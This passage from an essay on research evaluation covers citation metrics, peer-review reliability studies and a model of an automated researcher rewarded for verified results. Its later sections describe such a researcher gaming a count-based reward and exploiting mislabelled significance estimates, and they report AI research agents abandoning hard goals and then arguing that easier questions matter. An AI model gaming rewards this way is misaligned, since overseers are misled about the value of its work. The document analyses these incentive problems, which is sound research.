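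For each university and field, Traag and Waltman compared the share of papers that panels gave four stars with the share that were among the 10% most cited for their field and year. This adjustment for field and year, called field normalisation, keeps biologists from scoring higher than mathematicians just because biologists cite more. The correlation was above 0.8 in economics, clinical medicine, physics, chemistry and public health. In physics it was 0.86, and switching from panels to citations would typically have changed a university's share of four-star papers by about three percentage points. They estimated that a second panel might have disagreed with the first by nearly as much, but this estimate came from a model because nobody had repeated the panels' work.

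In mathematics the correlation was only 0.39. It rises to 0.96 if you compare the number of excellent papers instead of the share, but mostly because large departments have more papers of every kind.

Averaging explains how a measure can be poor for papers and good for universities. Suppose that citations and panel grades both reflect a paper's merit, plus separate random errors. The correlation between them is then

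$$r=\frac{V_{\text{merit}}}{\sqrt{(V_{\text{merit}}+V_{\text{citations}})(V_{\text{merit}}+V_{\text{panel}})}}$$

where each *V* is a variance. Say that merit has a variance of 1, the errors in citations have a variance of 4, and the errors in panel grades have a variance of 1. For single papers, the correlation is 1/√(5 × 2), or about 0.32.

Averaging over 100 papers from each department divides the variance of the errors by 100, to 0.04 and 0.01. If a tenth of the variance in merit comes from differences between departments, averaging does not reduce that tenth, so the variance in average merit is 0.1 + 0.9/100 = 0.109. The correlation rises to about 0.82, even though each paper's citation count is as unreliable as before.

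Averaging cancels out only random errors. If citations consistently undervalue novel work, they will undervalue all 100 papers from a department that specialises in it, and averaging won't reduce the error. Averaging also doesn't help someone who has one new result and wants to know whether it matters.

The agreement may be partly circular, because the panels in some fields had citation data and reviewers elsewhere may have looked up the counts. No independent standard would show whether the panels or the citations were right when they disagreed. Traag (2025), in a later review of research evaluation, calls this the fundamental problem, because research quality is "unobservable".

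### When citations become a target

Traag and Waltman do not recommend replacing the panels with citations, even in physics, partly because institutions might then pursue citations instead of good research. By their estimate, each four-star publication from the 2014 exercise was worth about £10,000 a year to an English university. If the funding bodies had used citations instead, getting a paper into the top 10% would have been worth a similar amount. The citations in the study date from a time when universities had much less to gain from inflating them, so the high correlations do not show what would happen after the switch. Averaging also could not remove the errors that gaming would create, since a department whose researchers trade citations with friends can raise the counts of all its papers at once.

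In the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment, drafted in 2012, a group of journal editors and publishers asked universities and funders not to use a journal's impact factor to judge individual papers or their authors. The impact factor is an average, so one heavily cited paper can raise it far above what a typical paper gets. If a journal publishes ten papers, and one gets 91 citations while the others get one each, the average is ten. Borchardt and colleagues report that *Nature Chemistry*'s chief editor noticed that most papers in his journal got fewer citations than its impact factor would suggest.

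The Leiden Manifesto, which five specialists in research metrics published in *Nature* in 2015, covers metrics more generally. Its first principle is that numbers should support expert judgement, not replace it. It also recommends using several indicators, because a single one invites gaming, and updating them as people adapt. Its authors include Waltman and Paul Wouters, who co-wrote the review of what citations mean. Neither document recommends that people stop counting citations.

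People can now buy citations. Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Citation manipulation through citation mills and pre-print servers*, posed as a fictional scientist and bought 50 citations from a company. AI is likely to make citations cheaper, because a system that can write a passable paper can also cite whatever its operator wants to promote. If a fake paper costs $5 to generate and cites 50 others, each citation costs ten cents.

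## Can expert reviewers tell which results will matter?

Citations take years to accumulate, and people can now buy them. An expert reviewer can judge a paper before anyone has cited it, or a proposal before anyone has done the work.

Researchers have tested reviewers' judgement in two ways. One is to give the same paper or proposal to several reviewers and see whether they agree. The other is to wait a few years and see whether the work the reviewers rated highly became more influential. Reviewers could easily agree with each other and still fail to predict influence. As Cortes and Lawrence (2021) point out in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, two committees that chose papers by the number of references would agree perfectly, but for a bad reason.

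### Two committees for the same papers

In 2014 Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence ran the programme at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. They sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. The committees reached different decisions on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 25.9%. Each committee rejected about three-quarters of the papers, so they would have agreed on many rejections by chance. But each also rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

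*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2021 repeat of the 2014 experiment, at a conference that was by then more than five times as large. The committees disagreed on 23.0% of 882 papers. They would have disagreed on 35.1% if they had accepted papers at random at the same rate. The results were similar to those of 2014, so growth had not made reviewing noticeably noisier.

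Beygelzimer and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if the conference had been more or less selective:

| Share of papers accepted | Accepted papers that the other committee would reject | The same, if both committees chose at random |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1% (only papers picked for a talk or a "spotlight") | 88.8% | 96.9% |
| 16.0% | 63.2% | 84.0% |
| 22.7% (the actual rate) | 50.6% | 77.3% |
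| 34.4% | 42.7% | 65.6% |

The top row is the closest to a judgement of importance, because the organisers chose those papers partly for their interest to a broad audience. One committee chose 29 of the duplicated papers and the other chose 25, but they agreed on only three, compared with about one expected by chance. The numbers are small, but they give little reason to think that experts can reliably pick out the very best papers.

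Some of the disagreement came from inconsistent checking rather than different views of importance. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the senior reviewers about the split decisions and got answers on 99 papers. In 48% of the responses, the reviewer said the paper was borderline and could have gone either way. Some of the other disagreements were about the value of the contribution, but in others one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed.

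The 2014 experiment came closer to separating the two judgements. Reviewers scored each paper's overall quality from 1 to 10 and also chose whether it could have a major impact or was unlikely to have much. The two committees' ratings had a correlation of 0.55 for quality and only 0.27 for impact.

The scale could account for much of this gap, even if reviewers don't disagree more about impact, because a question with two possible answers records less of what they think. Suppose two sets of normally distributed scores have a correlation of 0.55. If you replace every score with "high" or "low", splitting them at the middle, the correlation drops to about 0.37, although nobody has changed their mind. The drop would be smaller for an average of several reviewers' answers, and larger if they seldom chose "major impact".

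Authors also disagree about their own work. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked co-authors to rank their joint papers, the co-authors disagreed about the order roughly a third of the time.

### Reviewers of grant proposals

In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) imitated the NIH's review process by having 43 reviewers assess 25 real applications. They found no agreement among the reviewers about the applications' quality. The outcome seemed to depend more on which reviewer an application got than on the research it proposed.

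When reviewers discussed grant applications, the members of each panel persuaded one another, but a different panel would have reached a different consensus. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08 before they met. After discussion, it rose to 0.67 within panels but was −0.05 between panels.

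Erosheva and colleagues warned against reading too much into Pier and colleagues' study of mock reviews. According to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*, the NIH had eventually funded all the proposals, some after revision, so none was really weak. Erosheva and colleagues estimated reliability at above 0.6 across the full range of proposals at two funding agencies. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites lower estimates, of 0.18 to 0.37 for programmes at the US National Science Foundation and 0.38 to 0.55 for the Austrian Science Fund. Reviewers agree to some extent about which proposals are weak, but Pier and colleagues give good reason to doubt that reviewers can rank the good ones.

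A larger experiment looked at significance separately. Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, used scores from 412 scientists on 48 NIH proposals, with about 26 reviewers for each. They calculated how many reviewers' scores a funder would have to average to reach a reliability of 0.5, which they considered a reasonable minimum. The answer was about 12 for the overall score and 17 to 21 for significance, depending on how you define reliability.

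If it takes *k* reviewers to reach 0.5, then *n* reviewers reach

$$\text{reliability}=\frac{n}{n+k}.$$

The NIH typically uses three reviewers, which gives 3/(3 + 12) = 0.2 for the overall score and 3/(3 + 17) = 0.15 for significance. All of these proposals eventually won funding, so the figures would probably be higher for a typical mix of good and bad proposals.

Reviewers agreed most about the quality of the investigator. Forscher and colleagues suspect this is because reviewers can count a scientist's publications and past grants. Reviewers can easily agree on these counts, whether or not the counts help them judge the proposed research.

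So far, there is little evidence that choosing reviewers differently would make them agree much more. In *Why do reviewers disagree*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. They examined factors including reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to one another, and most of the effects they found were small.

### Ratings of published papers

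Reviewers might do better with a finished paper that has already passed peer review. *The Assessment of Science* (Eyre-Walker and Stoletzki, 2013) used two sets of ratings of papers published in 2005. For the first, two experts independently rated each of 716 biomedical papers for the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity. The second covered 5,811 papers that experts had recommended on Faculty of 1000, which picks out important papers in biology and medicine. More than one expert had rated 1,328 of these.

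Eyre-Walker and Stoletzki thought that merit, which they left undefined, probably depended largely on how important a paper seemed. Pairs of experts gave the same rating 47% of the time in the first set (a kappa of about 0.12) and 50% in the second (about 0.16). Chance alone would have produced about 40% agreement in both. McMaster's staff agreed far more closely about soundness, but they apply explicit rules, while the experts had to decide for themselves what merit was.

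The experts' ratings correlated more strongly with the journal's impact factor than with one another. Among Faculty of 1000 papers with 90 to 110 citations, experts rated papers from journals with an impact factor above 20 "exceptional" about ten times as often as papers from journals with an impact factor below 10. The journals may have been right to choose those papers, but an expert who knows where a paper appeared is not giving a fully independent opinion of it.

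### Do the scores predict influence?

Cortes and Lawrence looked up the papers from the 2014 conference seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between quality scores and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, which is not statistically significant. Reviewers' answers to the question about impact had a slightly higher correlation, at 0.16. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews was the best predictor, at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, which other researchers may also be more likely to cite.

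They also traced 680 of the rejected papers and found a correlation of 0.22 between quality scores and citations. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

The first half of this conclusion is fair, but the comparison between the two groups can be misleading. Accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and this narrow range lowers the correlation between scores and citations. Suppose that scores and citations are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.3 across all submissions. If a conference accepts the top quarter by score, the correlation will be about 0.15 among accepted papers and 0.22 among rejected ones, even though reviewers judge strong and weak papers equally well. The actual correlation for rejected papers was also 0.22. For accepted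 papers it was about two standard errors below 0.15, so reviewers may well have been worse at judging strong papers, but by less than the raw figures suggest.

Medical journals also turn away papers that go on to be influential. Siler, Lee and Bero followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to *Annals of Internal Medicine*, *The BMJ* and *The Lancet*, which accepted 62. Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance* (2014) reports that the accepted papers were cited more on average, but some rejected papers were later cited more than any accepted one.

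This is less damning than it sounds, because about 12 rejected papers eventually appeared elsewhere for every accepted one. Even if each accepted paper were three times as likely as each rejected one to become the most cited, the most cited paper would still be a rejected one 80% of the time. Editors had rejected 722 of the manuscripts without sending them to reviewers. Those that were later published got fewer citations than papers rejected after review, so the editors' first sorting had some value too.

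Economics journals offer better evidence that reviewers can tell which results will matter. The economists David Card and Stefano DellaVigna could follow rejected papers because economists often post drafts before publication. As Matt Clancy recounts in *What does peer review know*, papers with better reviews got more citations even among the rejected papers, which publication in a famous journal cannot explain.

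### One set of grants, two conclusions

The largest studies of prediction use the same data but seem to contradict each other. In 2015 the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha examined more than 137,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. The NIH gives each application a percentile score, and lower is better. Grants that scored one standard deviation worse, or about ten points, led to about 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer patents.

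Li and Agha compared grants from the same year and review panel, and adjusted for the applicants' past publications, grants and institutions. Reviewers' scores still predicted how well the research did, so reviewers seem to have learned something from the proposals that they could not have learned from the applicants' CVs. The scores were especially good at predicting extremely highly cited papers.

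*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now rarely funds grants with worse scores. Within this group, scores explained only about 1% of the variation in citations. A randomly chosen grant from the more cited half had a better score than one from the less cited half about 54% of the time. Of the grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% produced no citations.

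The two results are compatible. Fang and colleagues also found that each extra percentile point went with 9.6 fewer citations, so a ten-point difference went with about 96 fewer, a third of the 291 that the average grant in Li and Agha's data received. But the standard deviation was 574, so other differences between grants mattered far more than the score did. A funder that follows the scores across thousands of grants can expect more citations overall, but will often be wrong about which of two good proposals will do better.

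The narrow range of scores among funded grants also lowers the correlation. Percentile scores for all applications would have a standard deviation of about 29, compared with 10.2 for the grants Li and Agha studied and about 5.6 for those Fang and colleagues studied. Fang and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.09 between scores and citations. If the same straight line and the same amount of scatter held for all applications, the correlation would be about 0.4. The line cannot continue that far, because it would predict a negative number of citations for weak proposals. Still, a tiny correlation among the best-scoring fifth of applications does not show that reviewers are bad at sorting the full set.

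Both studies include only funded grants, because research that was never done has no citations to count, so neither can show how much important work the NIH turned down. Fang and colleagues' result is more useful to a funder choosing among excellent proposals, while Li and Agha's is better evidence that experts can recognise promising research at all.

### Do reviewers put soundness first?

A review panel could be good at judging significance and still give it little weight. Eblen, Wagner and colleagues (2016), in *How Criterion Scores Predict the Overall Impact Score and Funding Outcomes*, studied more than 123,700 NIH applications from 2010 to 2013, when reviewers still scored five criteria. The score for approach, meaning the research plan and its methods, was the best predictor of the overall score, followed by the score for significance.

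The data from Eblen and colleagues fit a preference for soundness, but don't prove it. Reviewers may care more about methods, perhaps because a flaw in a method is easier to point to than a lack of importance. But the same pattern could arise if they cared equally about both. Suppose the overall score is a plain average of approach and significance scores, which are unrelated. Suppose also that significance scores vary only half as much as approach scores, because most applicants choose a topic that sounds important. The overall score will then have a correlation of 0.89 with approach and 0.45 with significance, although both count the same.

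Journal reviewers may lean the other way, if Serra-Garcia and Gneezy are right that they relax their standards for interesting findings.

The philosopher Carole Lee (2015), in *Commensuration Bias in Peer Review*, examines how reviewers combine several criteria into one score. She argues that consistently putting some criteria ahead of others can distort which research gets published and funded. Reviewers who agree on the score for each criterion can also disagree about the total, because they weight the criteria differently. Suppose two reviewers both give paper A 9 for soundness and 4 for significance, and give paper B 6 for soundness and 8 for significance. The first reviewer counts soundness for 70% of the total and prefers A by 7.5 to 6.6. The second counts significance for 70% and prefers B by 7.4 to 5.5.

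At NeurIPS in 2014, the lowest quality score meant "Trivial or wrong or known." A reviewer could therefore give the same score to a false theorem and to a correct sum of two 50-digit numbers. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that reviewers should score clarity, rigour, significance and originality separately, and that the programme committee should decide how to combine the scores. Every review would then use the same weights, though those weights might still be wrong. *The Necessity of Commensuration Bias in Grant Peer Review* (Heesen, 2022) uses the theory of how groups combine preferences to argue that in many cases funders cannot avoid bias in how criteria are weighted.

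Averaging reviewers' scores also puts unusual ideas at a disadvantage. If two reviewers give a proposal 9 and a third gives it 3, its average is 7, so it loses to a proposal that all three rate 7.5. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, point out that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings, so a funder that uses simple averages is less likely to support them.

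### Testing each measure against the other

Most of these studies test reviewers' judgment by whether the work they favoured attracted citations. The previous section described studies that test citations against expert opinion. When reviewers and citations disagree, either could be wrong, and even when they agree, both could be wrong in the same way.

Eyre-Walker and Stoletzki test each against the other in a single paper. As in the earlier example about university departments, they treat ratings and citations as merit plus separate errors. Let *e*ₛ and *e*ᶜ be the variances of these errors, each divided by the variance in merit. The expected correlations are then

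$$r_{\text{two experts}}=\frac{1}{1+e_s},\qquad r_{\text{expert, citations}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+e_s)(1+e_c)}}.$$

For the Wellcome Trust papers, two experts' ratings had a correlation of 0.36, which makes *e*ₛ about 1.8. Experts' ratings and citations had a correlation of 0.38, which makes *e*ᶜ about 1.5. Error therefore accounts for more of the variation in both measures than merit does. If experts rate papers in famous journals highly only because of the journal, both errors are more than five times as large as the variation in merit.

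The calculation is sound if merit is the only thing that influences both expert judgments and citations. But the formulas would be the same if the shared influence were fashion or the laboratory's fame, so anything that impresses both reviewers and the people who cite papers counts as merit. An important result that both groups overlook would be scored as having little merit.

In *Expert Failure*, an editorial published with the paper, Eisen, MacCallum and Neylon (2013) doubt that any single objective measure of merit exists. Cortes and Lawrence also acknowledge that they had no independent record of which papers a conference should accept. No one has therefore tested reviewers' judgments or citation counts against importance itself.

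Using AI as a reviewer does not solve this problem. An AI system could easily produce the 17 or more ratings that Forscher and colleagues call for, but averaging removes only errors that differ between ratings, and copies of one model are likely to share many errors. If its developers train it to match reviewers' scores or citation counts, it may learn any biases in them. Asking experts to assess its work is not a very reliable test either, because in the 2026 experiment on papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, experts agreed only 59% of the time on how significant an AI reviewer's comment was.

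### What a better test would need

A better test would specify what the research is supposed to be important for. For example, a health funder could ask reviewers which of 200 proposed trials will change how doctors treat patients within ten years, and whether patients will live longer as a result. The reviewers would score significance separately from soundness, without seeing who wrote each proposal. The funder would keep the scores secret so that they could not affect how much attention the results got.

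The test would also have to include research that reviewers did not like. A lottery could do this, and Fang and colleagues recommend one for other reasons. They suggest that the NIH identify the top 20% of proposals and fund some of them at random, and note that New Zealand's Health Research Council already uses a lottery for one of its programmes. If reviewers scored the proposals before a random draw decided which ones got the money, the funder could later compare the scores with how the research turned out. To test reviewers across the whole range, the funder would also need to fund a few low-scoring proposals, which would be harder to justify to taxpayers.

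A test of expert reviewers would need many reviewers for each proposal. If the average of three reviewers' scores has a reliability of 0.15, its correlation with any outcome can hardly exceed √0.15, or about 0.39, even if the average from a very large panel would predict that outcome perfectly. With 20 reviewers, the limit rises to about 0.74. A test with three reviewers could therefore greatly understate how well experts predict as a group.

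Someone other than the original reviewers would have to judge the outcomes, without knowing the scores. Treatment guidelines alone would not be enough, because the experts who write them may overlook the same things as the reviewers. Patients' survival is a more independent measure, but a trial can matter by showing that a treatment does not work, and it is hard to trace one trial's effect on survival. Ten years would also be too short for much basic research, as the sleeping beauties show.

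Pure mathematics has no equivalent of patients' survival. Researchers could check whether a theorem later became essential to proving others, but mathematicians would still have to say which of those later theorems mattered.

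## What would a researcher rewarded only for verified results produce?

Since neither citations nor expert reviewers measure importance reliably, someone training an automated researcher may prefer to reward results that software can check. A simple mathematical model shows what such a researcher would choose to work on. Its numbers are illustrative, but the main conclusion holds for a wide range of them.

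Suppose the researcher has a budget of 100 units, in dollars or hours of computing, to spend on two kinds of question. A peripheral question takes 1 unit and has a 90% chance of producing a verified result, which is worth 1. A central question takes 20 units and has only a 10% chance of producing one, but that result is worth 400.

If the researcher works only on peripheral questions, it makes 100 attempts and gets 90 results, worth 90 in total. If it works only on central questions, it makes five attempts and gets half a result on average, worth 200. Central work is more than twice as valuable on average, but it produces far fewer results to count, and 59% of the time it produces none.

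Perhaps the researcher avoids central questions only because it is bad at them. Suppose its ability improves until a central question costs 5 and succeeds 90% of the time:

| How the researcher spends its budget | Attempts | Verified results | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peripheral questions | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Central questions, at first | 5 | 0.5 | 200 |
| Central questions, after it improves | 20 | 18 | 7,200 |

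Peripheral work still gives five times as many results, so a researcher rewarded by the count makes the same choice as before. But the researcher now gives up 7,110 units of value, compared with 110 at first.

If a question costs *c*, succeeds with probability *p* and gives a result worth *v*, then each unit of budget yields on average *p*/*c* results and *pv*/*c* of value. A researcher rewarded only for verified results maximizes *p*/*c* and ignores *v*. Even if central questions always succeeded, this researcher would choose them only when they cost less than about 1.1 each.

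### What would reverse the conclusion

The model makes several assumptions, and some of them matter a great deal:

| Assumption | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|
| Every verified result earns the same reward | The researcher switches to central questions if they pay more than 180 times as much at first, or more than 5 times as much after it improves |
| Peripheral questions never run out | If there are only 40, the improved researcher spends the other 60 units on central questions and gets about 11 results, worth 4,320 |
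| A central question yields nothing else that passes the check | Central work wins the count if each attempt also yields about 18 verified lemmas at first, or 4 after the researcher improves |
| Peripheral results are worth very little | If each is worth more than 2.2, peripheral work is the better choice at first; after the researcher improves, each would have to be worth more than 80 |
| The researcher chooses its own questions | If people assign it only central questions, it has no peripheral ones to choose |
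| The researcher cares only about the reward | If it also prefers interesting questions, it may choose some central ones anyway |

A developer could limit peripheral questions by not rewarding duplicates or sums of large numbers, but the researcher would then move on to the next easiest kind of question. Rewarding lemmas has a similar drawback, because a researcher can split one proof into dozens of them. An AI system that has learned from human papers may well prefer interesting questions to some extent, but training it to maximize the number of verified results would work against that preference.

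Counting results used to do less harm because, as Tao (2026) argues in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, progress on one goal of mathematics has usually come with progress on the others. People who solved a hard problem often also developed a new technique and trained students to use it, so the number of solved problems was a reasonable proxy for progress on the other goals. Tao finds it inadequate to aim only to solve as many problems as possible and verify the solutions, because mathematicians also need to understand the results and work them into the theory of their field.

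### Paying more for important results

One remedy is to multiply the reward for each result by an estimate of its significance. If the estimates were perfect, the researcher would switch to central questions at once.

The estimates of significance have to differ enough to outweigh the difference in the number of results. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), scientists and AI judges rated AI-generated hypotheses from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. The scientists rated weak ideas harshly, while the AI judges put nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale. If an AI judge of significance did the same, it might give peripheral results a 6 and central results a 7. The improved researcher would then earn 540 points for peripheral work and only 126 for central work.

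A wider scale would help with this, but the highest estimates also tend to be too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that this happens even when the estimates are unbiased. Suppose three options are all worth exactly zero, and your estimate of each has a standard deviation of 1. If you pick the option with the highest estimate, that estimate will average 0.85. With 30 options the average is about 2, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, and with a million it is nearly 5. A system that can generate ideas with little compute may well have a million options.

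The problem is smaller when the options really differ. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for three options with evenly spaced true values. When the values are one standard deviation apart, you pick the best option 73% of the time and still overestimate your choice by 0.54 on average. When they are two standard deviations apart, you pick the best option 92% of the time and the average overestimate falls to 0.21.

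An automated researcher could do more damage than this, because it can search for the estimator's errors. Suppose there are 20 central questions and 10,000 peripheral ones. The estimator labels all the central questions correctly, but it also labels 1% of the peripheral ones, or 100 questions, as central. The developer pays 400 for any verified result with that label. If the researcher can find out the labels in advance, it will spend its budget on the 100 mislabelled questions, because they are so cheap to answer. It will earn 36,000 for work worth 90, whereas it would earn 7,200 for working on the central questions.

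Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with what you knew beforehand. Here, only 20 of the 120 questions labelled central deserve the label, and results from all 120 are worth about 68 on average, so the developer should expect 68 from each result instead of 400. But if the developer only cuts the payment to 68, the researcher will make the same choice, because a mislabelled question still pays as much as a central one and costs a fifth as much.

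How badly an estimate fails also depends on how often it is very wrong. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that the problem is mild when errors follow a normal distribution, but that a proxy can become negatively correlated with the goal when very large errors are more common. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that if errors are independent of true value and very large errors are sufficiently more common than very large true values, selecting for ever higher scores eventually gives results no better than average.

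The extreme case may not apply to research, because a few results are vastly more important than the rest. Weighting by significance can also help when the estimates are poor. Suppose merit and errors are normally distributed, and you pick the highest-scoring of 1,000 proposals using scores with a reliability of 0.15, the figure for three NIH reviewers' ratings of significance. Your choice will be about 1.3 standard deviations better than the average proposal, compared with 3.2 if the scores were perfect.

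### What scientists produce when papers are the reward

Universities often count papers when they hire and promote staff, so many scientists already work under a milder version of this incentive. *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) examines papers that link a single factor, such as vitamin D, to a single health condition, such as depression. The papers use data from NHANES, a large US health survey whose data anyone can download.

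A search found 341 papers that each linked one factor to one health condition using the same dataset. Researchers published about four a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 by early October 2024. Free software can download and analyse the data, so a team can write another paper by changing the factor or the condition. One group submitted two papers on the same measure of body shape to two journals at the same time, and both journals accepted.

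These questions will not run out soon. The latest survey has over 700 variables, which makes more than 244,000 pairs. Even if no two variables were related, about 12,000 pairs would pass the usual test for statistical significance.

Many of the findings may therefore be false. When Suchak and colleagues adjusted the p-values in the 28 papers on depression to allow for 28 tests, only 13 of the associations remained statistically significant. Of 14 papers about one measure of inflammation, ten used only some of the available years of data, which makes it easier to find a pattern by chance. The NHANES papers are therefore partly an example of weak checking, as well as of correct but peripheral work. Suchak and colleagues accept that many of the associations hold up and interest scientists. They suspect that AI tools contributed to the increase, but did not establish which papers used them.

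*Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* provides a clearer example of peripheral work. It identifies 411 NHANES papers that examined the same factor and the same outcome as at least one other paper. Their number rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. Three factor-outcome pairs had six papers each. Even if all six papers on a pair are correct, the later ones add little, because they reanalyse the same survey instead of collecting new data.

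Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. But as a group, the AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than papers that did not use AI. Papers that cited the same AI paper also cited one another 22% less than usual, which suggests that researchers were working on the same popular problems without building on each other's work.

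The amount of available data explained where scientists used AI, but funding and a topic's earlier impact did not. This fits the incentive model, since plentiful data makes a question easier to answer. But the narrowing is small, and most of the data come from before scientists had chatbots. Hao and colleagues also say they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

AI can also lead researchers to study neglected questions. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, predicts protein structures that nobody has worked out in a laboratory. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on proteins with no previously known structure rose by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins whose structures were already known. This increase is not surprising, because AlphaFold made the neglected proteins easier to study. Hill and Stein found no similar change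 in early drug development.

### What AI research agents choose

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, gave AI agents sets of five related papers and had them propose new research. The 219,655 ideas were 7.5% less varied than human papers in the same areas, even though the agents were told to be original. About 90% of the ideas included a method not in the five papers, but only 10.5% included a new question.

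Tang and Yang also estimated each idea's likely impact from the citations of similar human papers. The estimates were 21% lower than the scores of the human papers that followed up the same work. This is weak evidence, because the method's estimates for human papers had a correlation of only 0.155 with actual citations. Mathematics was an exception on both variety and impact. Four of the five language models were also fairly small. The fifth, GPT-5.4, produced ideas that matched human papers on estimated impact but were even less varied.

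Other studies find plenty of variety. Bao and colleagues found that hypotheses from reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were as diverse as those of human authors. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had two coding agents test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, each in 20 separate runs. One agent's methods were about as varied as those of human teams, and the other tried nearly three times as many versions of the analysis. But in both studies the researchers supplied the problem, so agents that are good at finding different ways to answer a question may still be poor at finding new questions.

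Agents can also avoid the hard parts of a question that someone else chose. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents did all the engineering, but in both cases they dropped their most ambitious targets within ten hours and spent less than half of the money. The researchers who wrote the original papers rated both attempts 2 out of 4 for significance and rejected them. There were only two cases, and the reviewers knew an AI had done the work.

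In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) call this behaviour the streetlight effect, after the man who looks for his keys under a lamp because the light is better there. Without a clear measure of progress, agents may choose easier questions and then argue that those questions are important. Du and Chung added a supervisor that made each agent keep to its research plan for a minimum time. They also added regular prompts to reconsider whether the work mattered. On one task, agents rediscovered 75.8% of a published paper's findings with both additions and 57.9% without them.

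None of these studies compared agents trained on different rewards, so they do not test the incentive model directly. They suggest that some agents already favour easy questions, and rewarding them for verified results would give them another reason to do so.

### Do small results add up?

Small results accumulate, which is one defence of peripheral work. The model already includes this, since 90 results worth 1 each add up to 90. Accumulation would change the conclusion only if the results were worth much more together than separately.

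Results that matter little individually can be useful together. AlphaFold learned to predict protein structures from the ones that biologists had worked out over decades, many of which had interested few people. A single system could learn from all of them because biologists had stored them in a shared database in a common format.

The NHANES papers are much harder to combine. They use different years and look at one factor at a time, so anyone who wanted to understand all the factors would do better to analyse them together using the original survey data. There is also less reason to store a result that a machine can produce in seconds, such as the sum of two particular 50-digit numbers, because anyone who needs it can compute it then.

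### Could people sort the results later?

If most results are peripheral, experts would have to pick out the important ones afterwards, but their time is limited and papers are becoming very cheap to produce. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that one system wrote papers for about $15 each and another produced 100 in 228 hours. Conferences were already under strain, with submissions to NeurIPS rising from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026).

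If researchers write *k* times as many papers and the number of reviewers stays the same, each paper gets about 1/*k* of the attention it used to. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) makes this point and warns that a mass of adequate papers can hide the important ones.

Suppose the 18 central results from the model appear among 9,000 peripheral ones, and experts have time to assess 100. A filter removes some of the peripheral results first, without losing any central ones, and the experts choose at random from what remains:

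| Peripheral results removed | Results remaining | Central results the experts find |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9,018 | 0.2 |
| 95% | 468 | 3.8 |
| 99% | 108 | 16.7 |

Sorting later therefore works if the filter is extremely good. Such a filter would have to judge importance, and a developer who had one could have used it to choose the questions. Simple filters can still remove duplicates and incoherent papers. Tao expects such tools to save experts' time but doubts they can replace human referees.

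*AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) models what readers might do without a good filter. Readers can ignore a paper, check it, or trust it without checking, and they know how likely each author is to be right. Suppose a reader gains 1 by using a correct paper, loses 2 by using a wrong one, and loses 0.2 by checking. Readers then check authors who are right between 20% and 90% of the time, trust those above that range and ignore those below it. As papers take less effort to write, attention becomes scarcer and the loss from each check grows. At a loss of 0.5, the range shrinks to between 50% and 75%. At two-thirds, readers check nobody and use an author's reputation alone to decide whether to trust a paper.

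*The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) presents another model, in which making research easier to produce eventually reduces the total amount of verified knowledge, even if editors make the best possible decisions. Both models are about checking correctness, which Lean has made much easier in mathematics. Kuhle finds that if the effort of checking falls faster than the effort of writing, readers check more papers, including more by unknown authors. But Lean does not make importance easier to judge, so readers may still have to rely on reputation for that.

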